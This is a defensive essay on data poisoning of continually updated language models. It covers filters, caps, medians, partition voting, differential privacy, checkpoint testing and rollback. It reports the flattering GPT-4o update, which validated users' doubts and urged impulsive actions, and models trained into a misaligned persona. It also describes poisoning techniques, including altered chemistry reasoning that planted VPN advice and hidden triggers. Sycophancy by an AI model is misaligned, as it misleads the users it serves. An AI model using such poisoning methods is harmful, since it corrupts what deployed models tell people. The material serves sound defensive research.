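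The main difficulty in screening is that true and false updates can look alike. Plausible falsehoods and real news are both unfamiliar and fit with everything else people know, while attacks and corrections of outdated facts both contradict the record. A stricter filter lets in fewer falsehoods but also blocks more true updates, which leaves the model out of date. Better software can't remove this trade-off if it has only the text to go on.

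Somebody has to check the claims against a source outside the text. The company can ask the manager who sets the warranty, which takes a minute, and then update its reference before screening the June conversations. A developer who collects pages about a bridge could consult the town's archive, but can't do this for millions of subjects. Waiting for independent reports takes less work, but it also delays true news and works only if the reports really are independent.

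Reviewers need to see who submitted a claim and when, as well as the claim itself. If they can see that eight new accounts submitted the same date for a bridge on one evening, they have a reason to look it up. To measure how well review works, staff can add harmless invented facts to the queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove them all before training.

### What a good filter does to a million examples

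Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 training examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. That would be an excellent result by the standards of the tests above.

| | Poisoned | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95 | 9,999 |
| Kept | 5 | 989,901 |

The filter removes about 10,000 good examples to get rid of 95 bad ones, and leaves five. Fewer than 1 per cent of the examples it flags are poisoned. In general, if *t* is the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, *f* the share of good ones it wrongly flags, and π the poisoned share of the whole dataset, then

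share of flagged examples that are poisoned = *t*π / ( *t*π + *f*(1 − π) )

Because π is so small, *f* matters far more than *t*. Catching all 100 poisoned examples would barely change the result. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 good examples.

An operator could have people read the flagged examples instead of deleting them. At two minutes per example, this would take one person more than eight working weeks. It would save many of the good examples, but it would miss the other five poisoned ones because they weren't flagged.

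A random loss of 1 per cent of a large dataset would be harmless, but a filter's losses probably aren't random, because filters are most likely to flag news, corrections and obscure subjects. If the five surviving falsehoods all concern one small bridge, and the dataset originally had 20 accurate statements about it, 20 per cent of the statements about the bridge are false. That share rises to 33 per cent if the filter has also removed half of the accurate statements because they looked unfamiliar.

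Ordinary mistakes also make planted errors harder to identify. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) had a model judge 10,000 real documents. The model found a factual error in 1.81 per cent of them, and no factual claims to check in 31.44 per cent. At that rate, about 18,000 in a million documents would contain honest errors, or roughly 180 for each poisoned example. Removing honest errors is still worthwhile, but an operator who found an error could not conclude from that alone that somebody had planted it.

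### Rejecting examples by their measured effect

An older idea is to screen each example by its effect on the system rather than by its content. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, a program that learned from past email which words are signs of spam. The researchers filled spam messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the program learned to treat those words as signs of spam, even in ordinary email. Once these messages made up 1 per cent of the training set, the program was useless.

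Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, tests each message *Q* before the program learns from it:

impact of *Q* = errors after training on *T* and *Q* − errors after training on *T* alone

The training set *T* was 20 random messages, and the researchers counted the errors on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different random sets, averaged the results, and rejected the candidate message *Q* if adding it to *T* clearly did harm. On average, every attack message caused the program to misjudge at least 6.8 more of the legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors. In a small test with 120 ordinary spam messages, a threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 caught every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary ones.

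The method failed when the attacker targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. None of the 50 test messages resembled the bid, so the attack caused no measurable harm in the test. The method would also miss a false opening date for a bridge unless the test included a question about that bridge.

Testing each example separately would also take too long for a large model. SpamBayes could learn from 20 messages almost instantly, but in *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) needed 3 hours and 20 minutes on four high-end chips to train a model with 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples. Repeating that run 1,000 times, with a different example left out each time, would take about 139 days. Even then, the effect of a single example would probably be smaller than the random differences between runs. Testing whole batches is practical, but Clarke and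 colleagues' experiment with number lists showed that a batch can seem harmless until clean examples are added to it.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Screening would matter less if models gave less weight to bad sources without anyone's help. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found some evidence that they can. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

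1. The model saw definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions or answers.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had come with the reliable string, even though nothing in the second stage showed which definitions to believe. It had apparently learned to take in more from a source that had been useful before. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

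This kind of trust could also help an attacker. When the researchers made the strings only 95 per cent reliable, the model relied more on the string than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. A model could therefore accept occasional falsehoods from a source that is usually right, and a propagandist might publish accurate articles for years to exploit this. The researchers warn that a model might also trust widespread and consistent material, such as a popular conspiracy theory, in the same way.

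On one test, the model learned definitions marked with a completely new string better than those marked with the reliable one, which the researchers can't explain. All the experiments used artificial data, and nobody has shown that the effect is strong enough to protect a model trained on the web. It may offer some extra protection, but operators still need to filter the input.

### Harmless examples that add up to harm

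All of these filters judge examples one at a time, but some datasets do harm that no single example reveals. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A fact-checker might correct the bird names but would have no reason to expect them to affect answers about technology.

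In another of their experiments, every example was harmless by itself. The researchers collected 90 details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, but did not individually identify him. A model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, behaving in ways its developers would not want on many other subjects. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to notice what the 90 details had in common.

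This spread may follow a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often models showed a trained trait inside and outside the subject of their training. After a standard rescaling, the two rates fell close to a straight line. The line also predicted results for models that weren't used to fit it, more accurately for a flattering persona (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) than for an unsafe one (0.67). But making these predictions requires training the model first, so they can't replace screening.

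Chaudhari and colleagues gave a model a chosen behaviour in one subject by altering its training data in another. They started with 1,000 problems whose worked solutions teach a model to reason step by step, and altered the reasoning in ten of the chemistry solutions, leaving the questions and final answers correct. None of the 1,000 problems asked about privacy, but after training on them the model recommended a particular VPN service, which hides a user's internet traffic, in 69 per cent of its answers about online privacy.

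Planting a false belief was harder. When the altered chemistry solutions carried the idea that a VPN makes people completely anonymous, the model repeated it in 22 per cent of its answers. It repeated a false idea about chemistry in 43 per cent. The researchers suggest that correct information from the model's earlier training weakened the effect. The poisoned model also scored about 6 to 13 percentage points higher than the original on tests of mathematics and science, so a developer would have judged the dataset useful.

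Chaudhari and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the consistency of each solution's reasoning. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of clean solutions, it caught 4 per cent of the poisoned ones. In a dataset like theirs, this would remove about 20 clean solutions and most likely none of the ten poisoned ones. Harmful training data has also passed other kinds of automated screening. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

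Provenance could help considerably against the attack in *Thought-Transfer*, in which the attacker alters part of an existing public dataset and uploads the result. A developer who knows which dataset it came from can compare the two copies line by line and find the ten changed solutions without evaluating the chemistry. If the attacker writes a new dataset, there is no original to compare it with, and the developer has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

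## Limiting how much any one source can teach

Some poisoned examples will get past any filter, so an operator also needs to limit the harm they can do by restricting how far any one person, publisher or record can change the model. These limits don't require anyone to decide which claims are true. The work involved ranges from writing a few lines of code that count ratings to training dozens of separate models.

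### Caps on accounts and claims

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of training examples from each account. In the tests in *LLM Hypnosis*, false financial news began to have a reliable effect at about 100 poisoned ratings. If 100 are enough to teach a claim, a cap of five ratings per account means the attacker needs 20 accounts. But the cap has to apply for as long as the model keeps learning. If it resets every quarter, five accounts can supply the same 100 ratings within a year.

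Caps discard little of what honest users contribute, because few of them say much about any one subject. In the heater company's training set, 15 of the 60 conversations about the warranty's length gave the false answer. If those 15 came from two accounts and the 45 accurate ones came from 45 different customers, keeping one conversation per account on each subject would cut the false share from 25 to about 4 per cent without removing any accurate conversations.

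The operator can also limit a new claim to, say, 50 training examples until someone has checked it. This works however many accounts the attacker has, as long as the software recognises reworded versions of the claim. Applying the same cap to every claim would increase the share of false examples, because true claims usually appear more often than false ones. If 400 conversations give the right warranty period and 15 give the wrong one, a cap of 20 per claim raises the share that are wrong from under 4 per cent to 43 per cent.

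Even when everyone is held to the same cap, who rates what can change what a model learns. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) fixed how many chatbot replies each person judged and how many people judged each reply. They changed only who judged which reply, using past judgements to assign each one to the people most likely to call it unsafe. Everyone judged honestly, but a language model trained on their judgements flagged 63 percentage points more replies as unsafe in one design and 5 to 9 points more in three others. One of those smaller effects could have been chance. Most chatbots let users choose what to rate, so an attacker can use all their permitted ratings on one product. A cap should therefore apply to each subject as well as to each account's total.

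### What it costs to be 20 people

How well a cap of five per account works depends on how much it costs to open 20 accounts. If an email address is enough, 20 accounts cost almost nothing. If the operator requires a phone number or payment card that costs the attacker $2, they cost $40, which might put off a prankster but not a marketer. The heater company could do better by counting only customers who have registered a heater's serial number, because each false account would then cost as much as a heater. This still wouldn't stop 20 real owners of broken heaters, who all have the same reason to lie.

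Reputation systems give new accounts little weight at first, which makes them less useful to attackers. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes this for Community Notes, the system in which X users rate one another's corrective notes on posts. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could rate many notes honestly to build a reputation and then misuse it on a few. A coordinated group could even shift the standard that the system uses to judge everyone's reputation.

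Checking where information came from helps most when an attacker can't forge its origin, as with the memory defences described earlier. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), considering each note's origin stopped attacks on an agent's memory that otherwise succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, but the protection weakened when attackers forged the origin.

### Counting independent sources

For text from the web, an operator can refuse to train on a new claim until, say, three independent sources have reported it. But it is hard to establish that sources are independent. If three analysts predict that a firm will fail, one may have studied its accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers, or all three may have read the same credit report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses this example and proves that it is generally impossible to tell from the reports alone which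 has happened.

Bara then had language models write reports on invented documents, and combined the reports as if each were independent evidence. With one report, the true value fell within the estimated range 94 per cent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, this dropped to 26 per cent, because the extra reports narrowed the range without adding evidence. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 different documents.

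In a simple statistical model that Bara analyses, *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. If ρ is 0.5, then 20 reports are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. A propaganda network that reposts one story on 150 sites would therefore fail a three-source test, provided the operator knows that the sites are connected.

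Software that merges similar texts can't establish how many independent sources are behind a set of reports. In Bara's test of one such method, changing how the reports were written altered the apparent number of sources by about 1.4, while quadrupling the true number altered it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change. An operator has to look at ownership, links and dates instead, and this information is incomplete for most web pages.

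### Medians instead of averages

*Robust aggregation* means combining contributions in a way that a few extreme ones cannot upset. Suppose seven customers report how many minutes a heater takes to warm a small greenhouse:

18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 400

The mean is about 74 minutes, and the person who reported 400 could raise it as high as they liked by reporting a larger number. The median, or middle value, is 20, and it would still be 20 if that person reported 4,000. But if seven people report 400 and only six customers report honestly, the median becomes 400.

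Training can use the same idea. Each person's data produces a small adjustment to every weight. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, but a robust rule might take their median. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several rules on a medical model that ten hospitals trained together. With plain averaging, five fake hospitals made the model barely better than guessing. Robust rules kept working while the fakes were a minority, but one that relied on a median failed when there were 15 of them. The paper proposes checking participants' identities first, because a median can only protect the model when most participants are honest.

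Medians have a serious drawback for teaching facts. If 60 of 10,000 customers mention the warranty, the other 9,940 contribute almost no change to what the model says about it, so the median change is close to zero and the model learns neither the lie nor the truth. Robust rules are better suited to questions most contributors have answered, such as whether they prefer short replies.

For preference tuning, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median of the estimates, so a rater gains less from lying as the amount of data grows. The paper also proves that, with *k* raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best possible model would give them. Estimating each person's preferences also takes many ratings per person,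 which conflicts with a cap of five.

An operator could instead give each vote its own weight. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the model treats the probability of a recorded vote as

½ + (*w* − ½)*m*

where *m*, between −1 and 1, measures how well the vote agrees with the model's current estimate of people's preferences. A weight *w* of 1 counts the vote normally, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method assumes that most votes are reliable and lowers the weights of the few that don't fit. If ten coordinated votes say the warranty lasts ten years and one honest vote says two, the honest vote is the one that doesn't fit.

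### What a dishonest majority leaves possible

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what anyone can learn when a share α of the data is honest and the rest could be anything. If more than half is honest, their method can estimate an average with an error comparable to σ, the natural spread of the honest data. If half or less is honest, no method can guarantee the right answer, because the false data could perfectly imitate honest data with a different average. But their method can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within roughly σ/√α. The list gets longer as α gets smaller.

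The reasoning is that false data can either resemble the honest data and do little harm, or differ from it and form a separate group. The learner can then use a small amount of verified data to pick the right answer from the list. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

These proofs cover averages and other problems that are mathematically much simpler than training a language model. The lists can also be rather imprecise, which *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies as a weakness of earlier methods. Still, the approach is useful to anyone maintaining a set of facts. If 36 pages give a false opening date for a bridge and four give the correct one, a majority vote would pick the false date, but an operator who lists both can have someone check them.

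### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence with a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned records contain. The operator divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Every model answers each question, and the system gives the most common answer. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, so adding one record cannot move the others.

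One extra record therefore affects only one model. At worst, it gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so if they have *n*₁ and *n*₂ votes, *r* poisoned records cannot change the result as long as

*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*r*

Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11 that the warranty lasts two years. If the attacker changes 14 votes, the true answer still wins 26 to 25, but changing 15 reverses the result. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part. If the operator assigned whole accounts to parts, rather than single records, this vote would be safe against 14 dishonest accounts, however much each submitted.

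The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column of the table shows how many photographs an attacker could add or remove without stopping the system from classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
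|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, as most answers were already wrong |

This is rarely practical for large language models, because 51 models take up 51 times the storage and all of them have to run for every answer. They would also get fewer obscure facts right. If only four pages mention the bridge, at most four of the 51 models were trained on any of those pages, and the other 47 have to answer without that information.

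A better method might not avoid this problem. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is right, partition voting is already close to the best possible defence, and subjects with few examples will always be easy to poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds, however, that a few models can give stronger guarantees than very many if each one is robust by itself, though its guarantees cover only attackers who change labels.

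Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where the models can share most of their weights. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) gave each of 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights its own share of 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools. They trained only a small set of added weights for each copy, which took less than two hours on one chip. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different tool.

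Together, the 500 copies chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before training. This doesn't show how much better a single model trained on all 50,000 examples would have done. Answering took 150 seconds on one chip instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

Free text is harder to protect than a choice of tool, because changing one word affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker also used DPO to train 20 copies of each of three models, giving each copy a different part of a set of human preferences. With basic vote counting, they could guarantee that one poisoned preference pair would leave about the first six tokens of a reply unchanged. With nine poisoned pairs, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. Because a changed word isn't necessarily false, they then calculated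 how hard it would be to produce a particular harmful reply, which gave guarantees that covered many more tokens.

Voting worked better against an actual attack than the guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data to promote chosen names, rather than to plant false facts. Voting lowered the attack's success rate for every model and name they tried, in one case from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

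### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a property of some training methods, and its original purpose was to stop models from revealing people's data. Training involves chance, so the same data could produce many slightly different models. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε. One possible outcome is a model that gives the wrong warranty period, so the same property limits poisoning. If that outcome has probability *p* without any poison, then *k* poisoned records can raise it to at most

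*e*^(*k*ε) × *p*

The protection weakens quickly as poisoned records multiply. The table assumes that *p* is 0.1 per cent.

| Poisoned records | Highest possible probability, ε = 0.1 | Highest possible probability, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.15% | No limit |
| 50 | 15% | No limit |
| 70 | No limit | No limit |

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved a similar limit on how close an attacker can bring a model to a chosen target. To cut the expected distance to a tenth, an attacker must poison at least 24 records when ε is 0.1, but at least two when ε is 2. Their attacks on small statistical models succeeded with enough poisoned records, although the models resisted better than the bound guarantees.

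To make training private, developers limit how much each record can change the weights and add random noise to every adjustment. Google did this throughout the training of *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion weights. Its guarantee uses an ε of 2 (plus an allowance too small to matter here) and applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens. Repeated stretches count separately, so the guarantee in the table no longer limits an attacker who gets four copies of a page into the training data.

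VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so private training may not explain the whole gap, but VaultGemma's developers liken its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training can itself lead to false statements. When a privately trained model failed to learn a fact, it often made something up instead of leaving the fact out. In articles on scientific subjects, 39.5 per cent of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were accurate, compared with 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's.

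They also taught invented facts to GPT-2, a small older model. Without noise, it learned facts that it saw 15 times. With ε at 30, it had to see a fact 900 times, and with ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times. An ε of 30 gives practically no protection against poisoning, since a single record could multiply a probability by about 10 trillion. In this experiment, at least, any setting strict enough to limit a false fact would also have prevented the model from learning true ones.

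*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies a stricter form of differential privacy that limits the effect of everything one user has submitted. Fifty poisoned records from one account would then count as one change. The attacker would again need more accounts, so this form also depends on keeping out fake accounts.

### Choosing what an update can change

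An operator can use ratings to teach a model style without teaching it facts. DPO learns from the difference between two replies. If the operator keeps only pairs in which both replies state the same facts, any false claim appears in both, and its effects should largely cancel out. Software can check whether two replies agree without checking whether they are true, and this check would exclude coin-flip pairs, whose replies contradict each other. A thumbs up applies to a single reply, with no second reply to compare, so the operator would have to leave out ratings of factual replies. Neither rule would stop the insecure-code attack, because both programs do what the user asked.

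Keeping the new model close to its reference version, as KTO and DPO already do, gives less protection. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a model trained on false replies written directly into the data repeated the false claims in 93 per cent of its open-ended answers.

A stronger pull towards the reference model also blocks true corrections. In the earlier DPO example, where the original model strongly favoured the true answer and 75 per cent of votes were dishonest, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the rate of false answers from 98 per cent to under 1 per cent. But if the original model had favoured a false answer just as strongly and 75 per cent of votes had been honest, a β of 0.5 would have kept the rate of true answers below 1 per cent.

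Isolation limits how many people a successful attack can reach. A provider can leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of added weights for each business customer, using only that customer's data. A false claim from one customer's users could then never reach another customer. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 sets of added weights on 100 examples each, which suggests that this need not cost much.

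However, isolation gives an attacker a larger share of a smaller dataset. Fifty poisoned ratings are 0.005 per cent of a million, but 10 per cent of the 500 that one business might collect. The business therefore needs its own caps on how much each account can contribute, and its users are still exposed to poisoning by one another. It also misses useful corrections from other businesses' users.

### When the lone source is right

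These limits can also block correct information that comes from only one source. The first customer to report that a thermostat fails in damp greenhouses may look like a liar with one account, and a town's archive may be the only accurate source for the date of its bridge. The problem is worst for obscure subjects, which are also the most vulnerable to poisoning.

A cap on how much each account can teach the model takes little influence from the honest customer, who reported the fault only once, because a model seldom learns a fact from one example. Even without a cap, that report would probably have made no difference, but an attacker could have repeated a false one until the model learned it.

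The operator can also keep the claim in a searchable store instead of training on it. The heater company's assistant could then mention the thermostat report and say that only one customer had made it. This helps less when a developer's model has to answer without searching.

Someone can also check the claim, for example by putting a thermostat in a damp greenhouse. Once the operator knows the answer, it can write several dozen varied training examples, which would teach the fact far better than the customer's one message. A source with authority, such as the manager who sets the warranty, shouldn't need corroboration, but the operator then has to prevent anyone from impersonating the manager.

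The objection is much stronger against medians, voting and differential privacy, because they suppress rare information even after someone has confirmed it. An operator who wants a model to learn uncommon facts should rely on caps, provenance and checking, and reserve those three methods for behaviour that thousands of honest examples cover, such as which tool an assistant should use.

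## Testing an update and undoing the damage

Filters and caps act on the training data. To find out what a model has learned, an operator has to test the new checkpoint, which is much easier with an older checkpoint for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with hidden triggers and searched for the triggers as an outside auditor might, with access to the weights but no training data or clean copy of the model. Three search methods guided by the model's own mathematics never found the trigger. Trying about 24,000 strings one by one worked wherever the trigger had a strong effect, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Operators who train a model themselves have both the training data and a clean copy, unless they delete them.

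### A procedure for each release

For a model that keeps learning, a careful release goes as follows:

1. Freeze a reference checkpoint, a version that has passed every test, and never train it further.
2. Ask the new checkpoint the canary questions.
3. List the claims in the new training data, and ask the old and new checkpoints about each one.
4. Have someone check the answers that changed, and run the belief tests on any that look wrong.
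5. Release the new checkpoint to a few users.
6. Watch what the model tells them as well as how they react.
7. Keep the previous checkpoint ready to run, and store the data behind every update.

The operator should compare each new checkpoint with both the previous checkpoint and the frozen reference, because small changes add up. In an earlier example, a model favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" by a log-likelihood difference of 2.77. If each update lowered this by 0.1, no comparison between successive checkpoints would look alarming, but the model would favour "tiger" after 28 updates. At one update every five hours, the pace Cursor has reported, that would take less than six days.

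Comparing the old and new checkpoints' answers on claims from the new data greatly reduces what people have to read. Suppose the heater company's 5,000 conversations contain 300 distinct claims, and the checkpoints give different answers on 12 of them. An employee can check those 12 answers in a morning. Some of the changes will be true, such as a longer warranty, and staff then also need to update the canary question.

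The comparison should cover how strongly the model prefers the true answer to the false one, as Churina and colleagues recommend, as well as which answer it gives. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on false statements about capital cities. It still got some of the facts right, and a test that only marked answers right or wrong would have passed those, but its average log-likelihood margin in favour of the truth on them had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 per token.

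Direct questions can also be a poor guide to how a model will use a fact. Tian and Rizoiu used a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses seven answers to choose one of eight cities. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 per cent of direct tests, but their answers led to it in only 3 to 21 per cent of games. Game results could also change when the direct answer did not. After 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases included 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice had changed to the false capital. Step 4 should therefore include tasks that depend on the claim, and staff should try a few on important subjects even when the direct answer has not changed.

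Staff also have to check answers for the claim itself, not just its details. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading bushfire posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson. Only seven of those gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other eight.

### Why benchmarks miss a planted fact

MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. A false fact that makes a model get one more question wrong lowers its score by 0.007 percentage points, and most false facts would not change any of its answers.

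A larger fall in the score is hard to interpret too. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training a model with 9 billion weights on false capitals cut its MMLU score by 4.39 points. Training on the true capitals cut it by nearly as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily have been chance. In a similar experiment on a fact about the spleen, the score fell by 8 points, of which the false content accounted for about 0.2. Most of the fall came from training on such a narrow set of data. An operator would have to train a second model on a clean version of the same data to separate the two causes.

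Specialised benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than their clean versions on a set of medical exam questions.

Benchmarks are still worth running because they catch general damage. Hughes and colleagues also found that some of their poisoned models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or readily complied with requests they should have refused. Such a change gives testers a reason to investigate further.

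### Coverage and false alarms

Canary questions address particular facts, but nobody can ask about everything. If an attacker picks one of 10 million possible facts at random, 1,000 canary questions have a 0.01 per cent chance of covering it. With 100,000 questions the chance is still only 1 per cent. An attacker who plants many facts is easier to catch. If *c* is the share of facts covered and *m* the number planted at random, then

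chance of covering at least one = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*m*

With 1,000 questions and 1,000 planted facts, this is about 10 per cent.

The operator can improve its chances because real attackers do not choose subjects at random. Suppose half of all attacks concern 2,000 subjects where an attacker could make money or do serious harm, such as warranties, drug doses and product safety. If the operator spends all 1,000 questions on those subjects, the chance of covering a single planted fact rises to 25 per cent. The questions should stay secret, since an attacker who knew them could choose a subject they don't cover. They must also stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the right answers to the canary questions while getting neighbouring facts wrong.

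Questions drawn from the new data have much better coverage because they cover whatever the attacker submitted. They miss the false claim if no example states it, as with the altered chemistry solutions that changed a model's advice about online privacy.

Frequent updates also cause many false alarms. A model updated every five hours has about 34 updates a week, so a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate stops about 1.7 clean updates a week. If one real attack reaches this test each year, staff will see around 87 false alarms for every real attack, and they will probably start overriding the test.

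If each of 1,000 canary questions independently gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, 63 per cent of clean updates will trigger at least one. To keep that figure at 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate for each question must be about 0.005 per cent.

Repeating a failed test helps if random variation between replies caused the alarm. If an update is stopped only when it fails both tests, and the results are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, or roughly one clean update stopped every 12 weeks. However, a test that catches 80 per cent of poisoned updates then catches only 64 per cent. An operator could instead keep the single test and update once a week, which would mean about one false stop every 20 weeks and leave time for more thorough tests. But Cursor's engineers point out that training works less well on older data.

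Releasing an update to a few users first catches common problems much better than rare ones. If the heater company gave the new checkpoint to 5 per cent of its customers for a week, it would see about 460 conversations, of which perhaps five would concern the warranty's length. A change in tone would affect nearly all 460, but the company would notice it only if it measured tone.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

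The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was not an attack, but it shows how a change that affected conversations everywhere could pass such a trial. OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval.

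User ratings were part of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down to those OpenAI already used. It also changed memory and how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's longer account of 2 May attributed it to the combination of changes in the update and called this an early assessment. Neither reports results from training the model without the new signal from user ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

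OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the expert testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

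The user trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, and a model trained to win approval will do well on those. The heater company would make the same mistake if it judged a new checkpoint by how often customers pressed "resolved", since the false answer about the warranty is more popular. At least one release test should measure something that the training did not reward.

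OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Between Friday and Sunday night, a company releasing a new checkpoint every five hours could have released about ten more, each trained on users' reactions to the last.

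Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

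The episode is good evidence that honest, uncoordinated ratings can push a model in a direction its developer does not want. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because the ratings changed the model's manner rather than its knowledge of a particular fact. They also came from a service with 500 million weekly users, where a few dishonest accounts might have had no noticeable effect.

### Going back and finding the source

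Returning to an older checkpoint, or *rollback*, is the most reliable repair, because weights from before the poisoning cannot contain the false claim. It also discards every good change made since that checkpoint. Rollback works only if the operator has kept a checkpoint that is old enough. At 34 updates a week, undoing a falsehood that went unnoticed for three weeks means going back about 100 checkpoints.

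Staff can find the right checkpoint by testing the middle one with the relevant question, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about seven rounds for 100 checkpoints. The answer may flip some time after the model starts learning the false claim, so it is safer to return to the point where the model's preference for the truth began to fall.

Meanwhile, the operator can add the correct fact to the model's instructions, much as OpenAI changed its system prompt. The operator also has to quarantine the false examples, or the model will learn the claim again in the next training run.

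The search through the checkpoints identifies the update that introduced the claim, and therefore the batch of data it used. Staff can then search that batch for different wordings of the claim and use the provenance records to find everything else from the accounts that submitted it.

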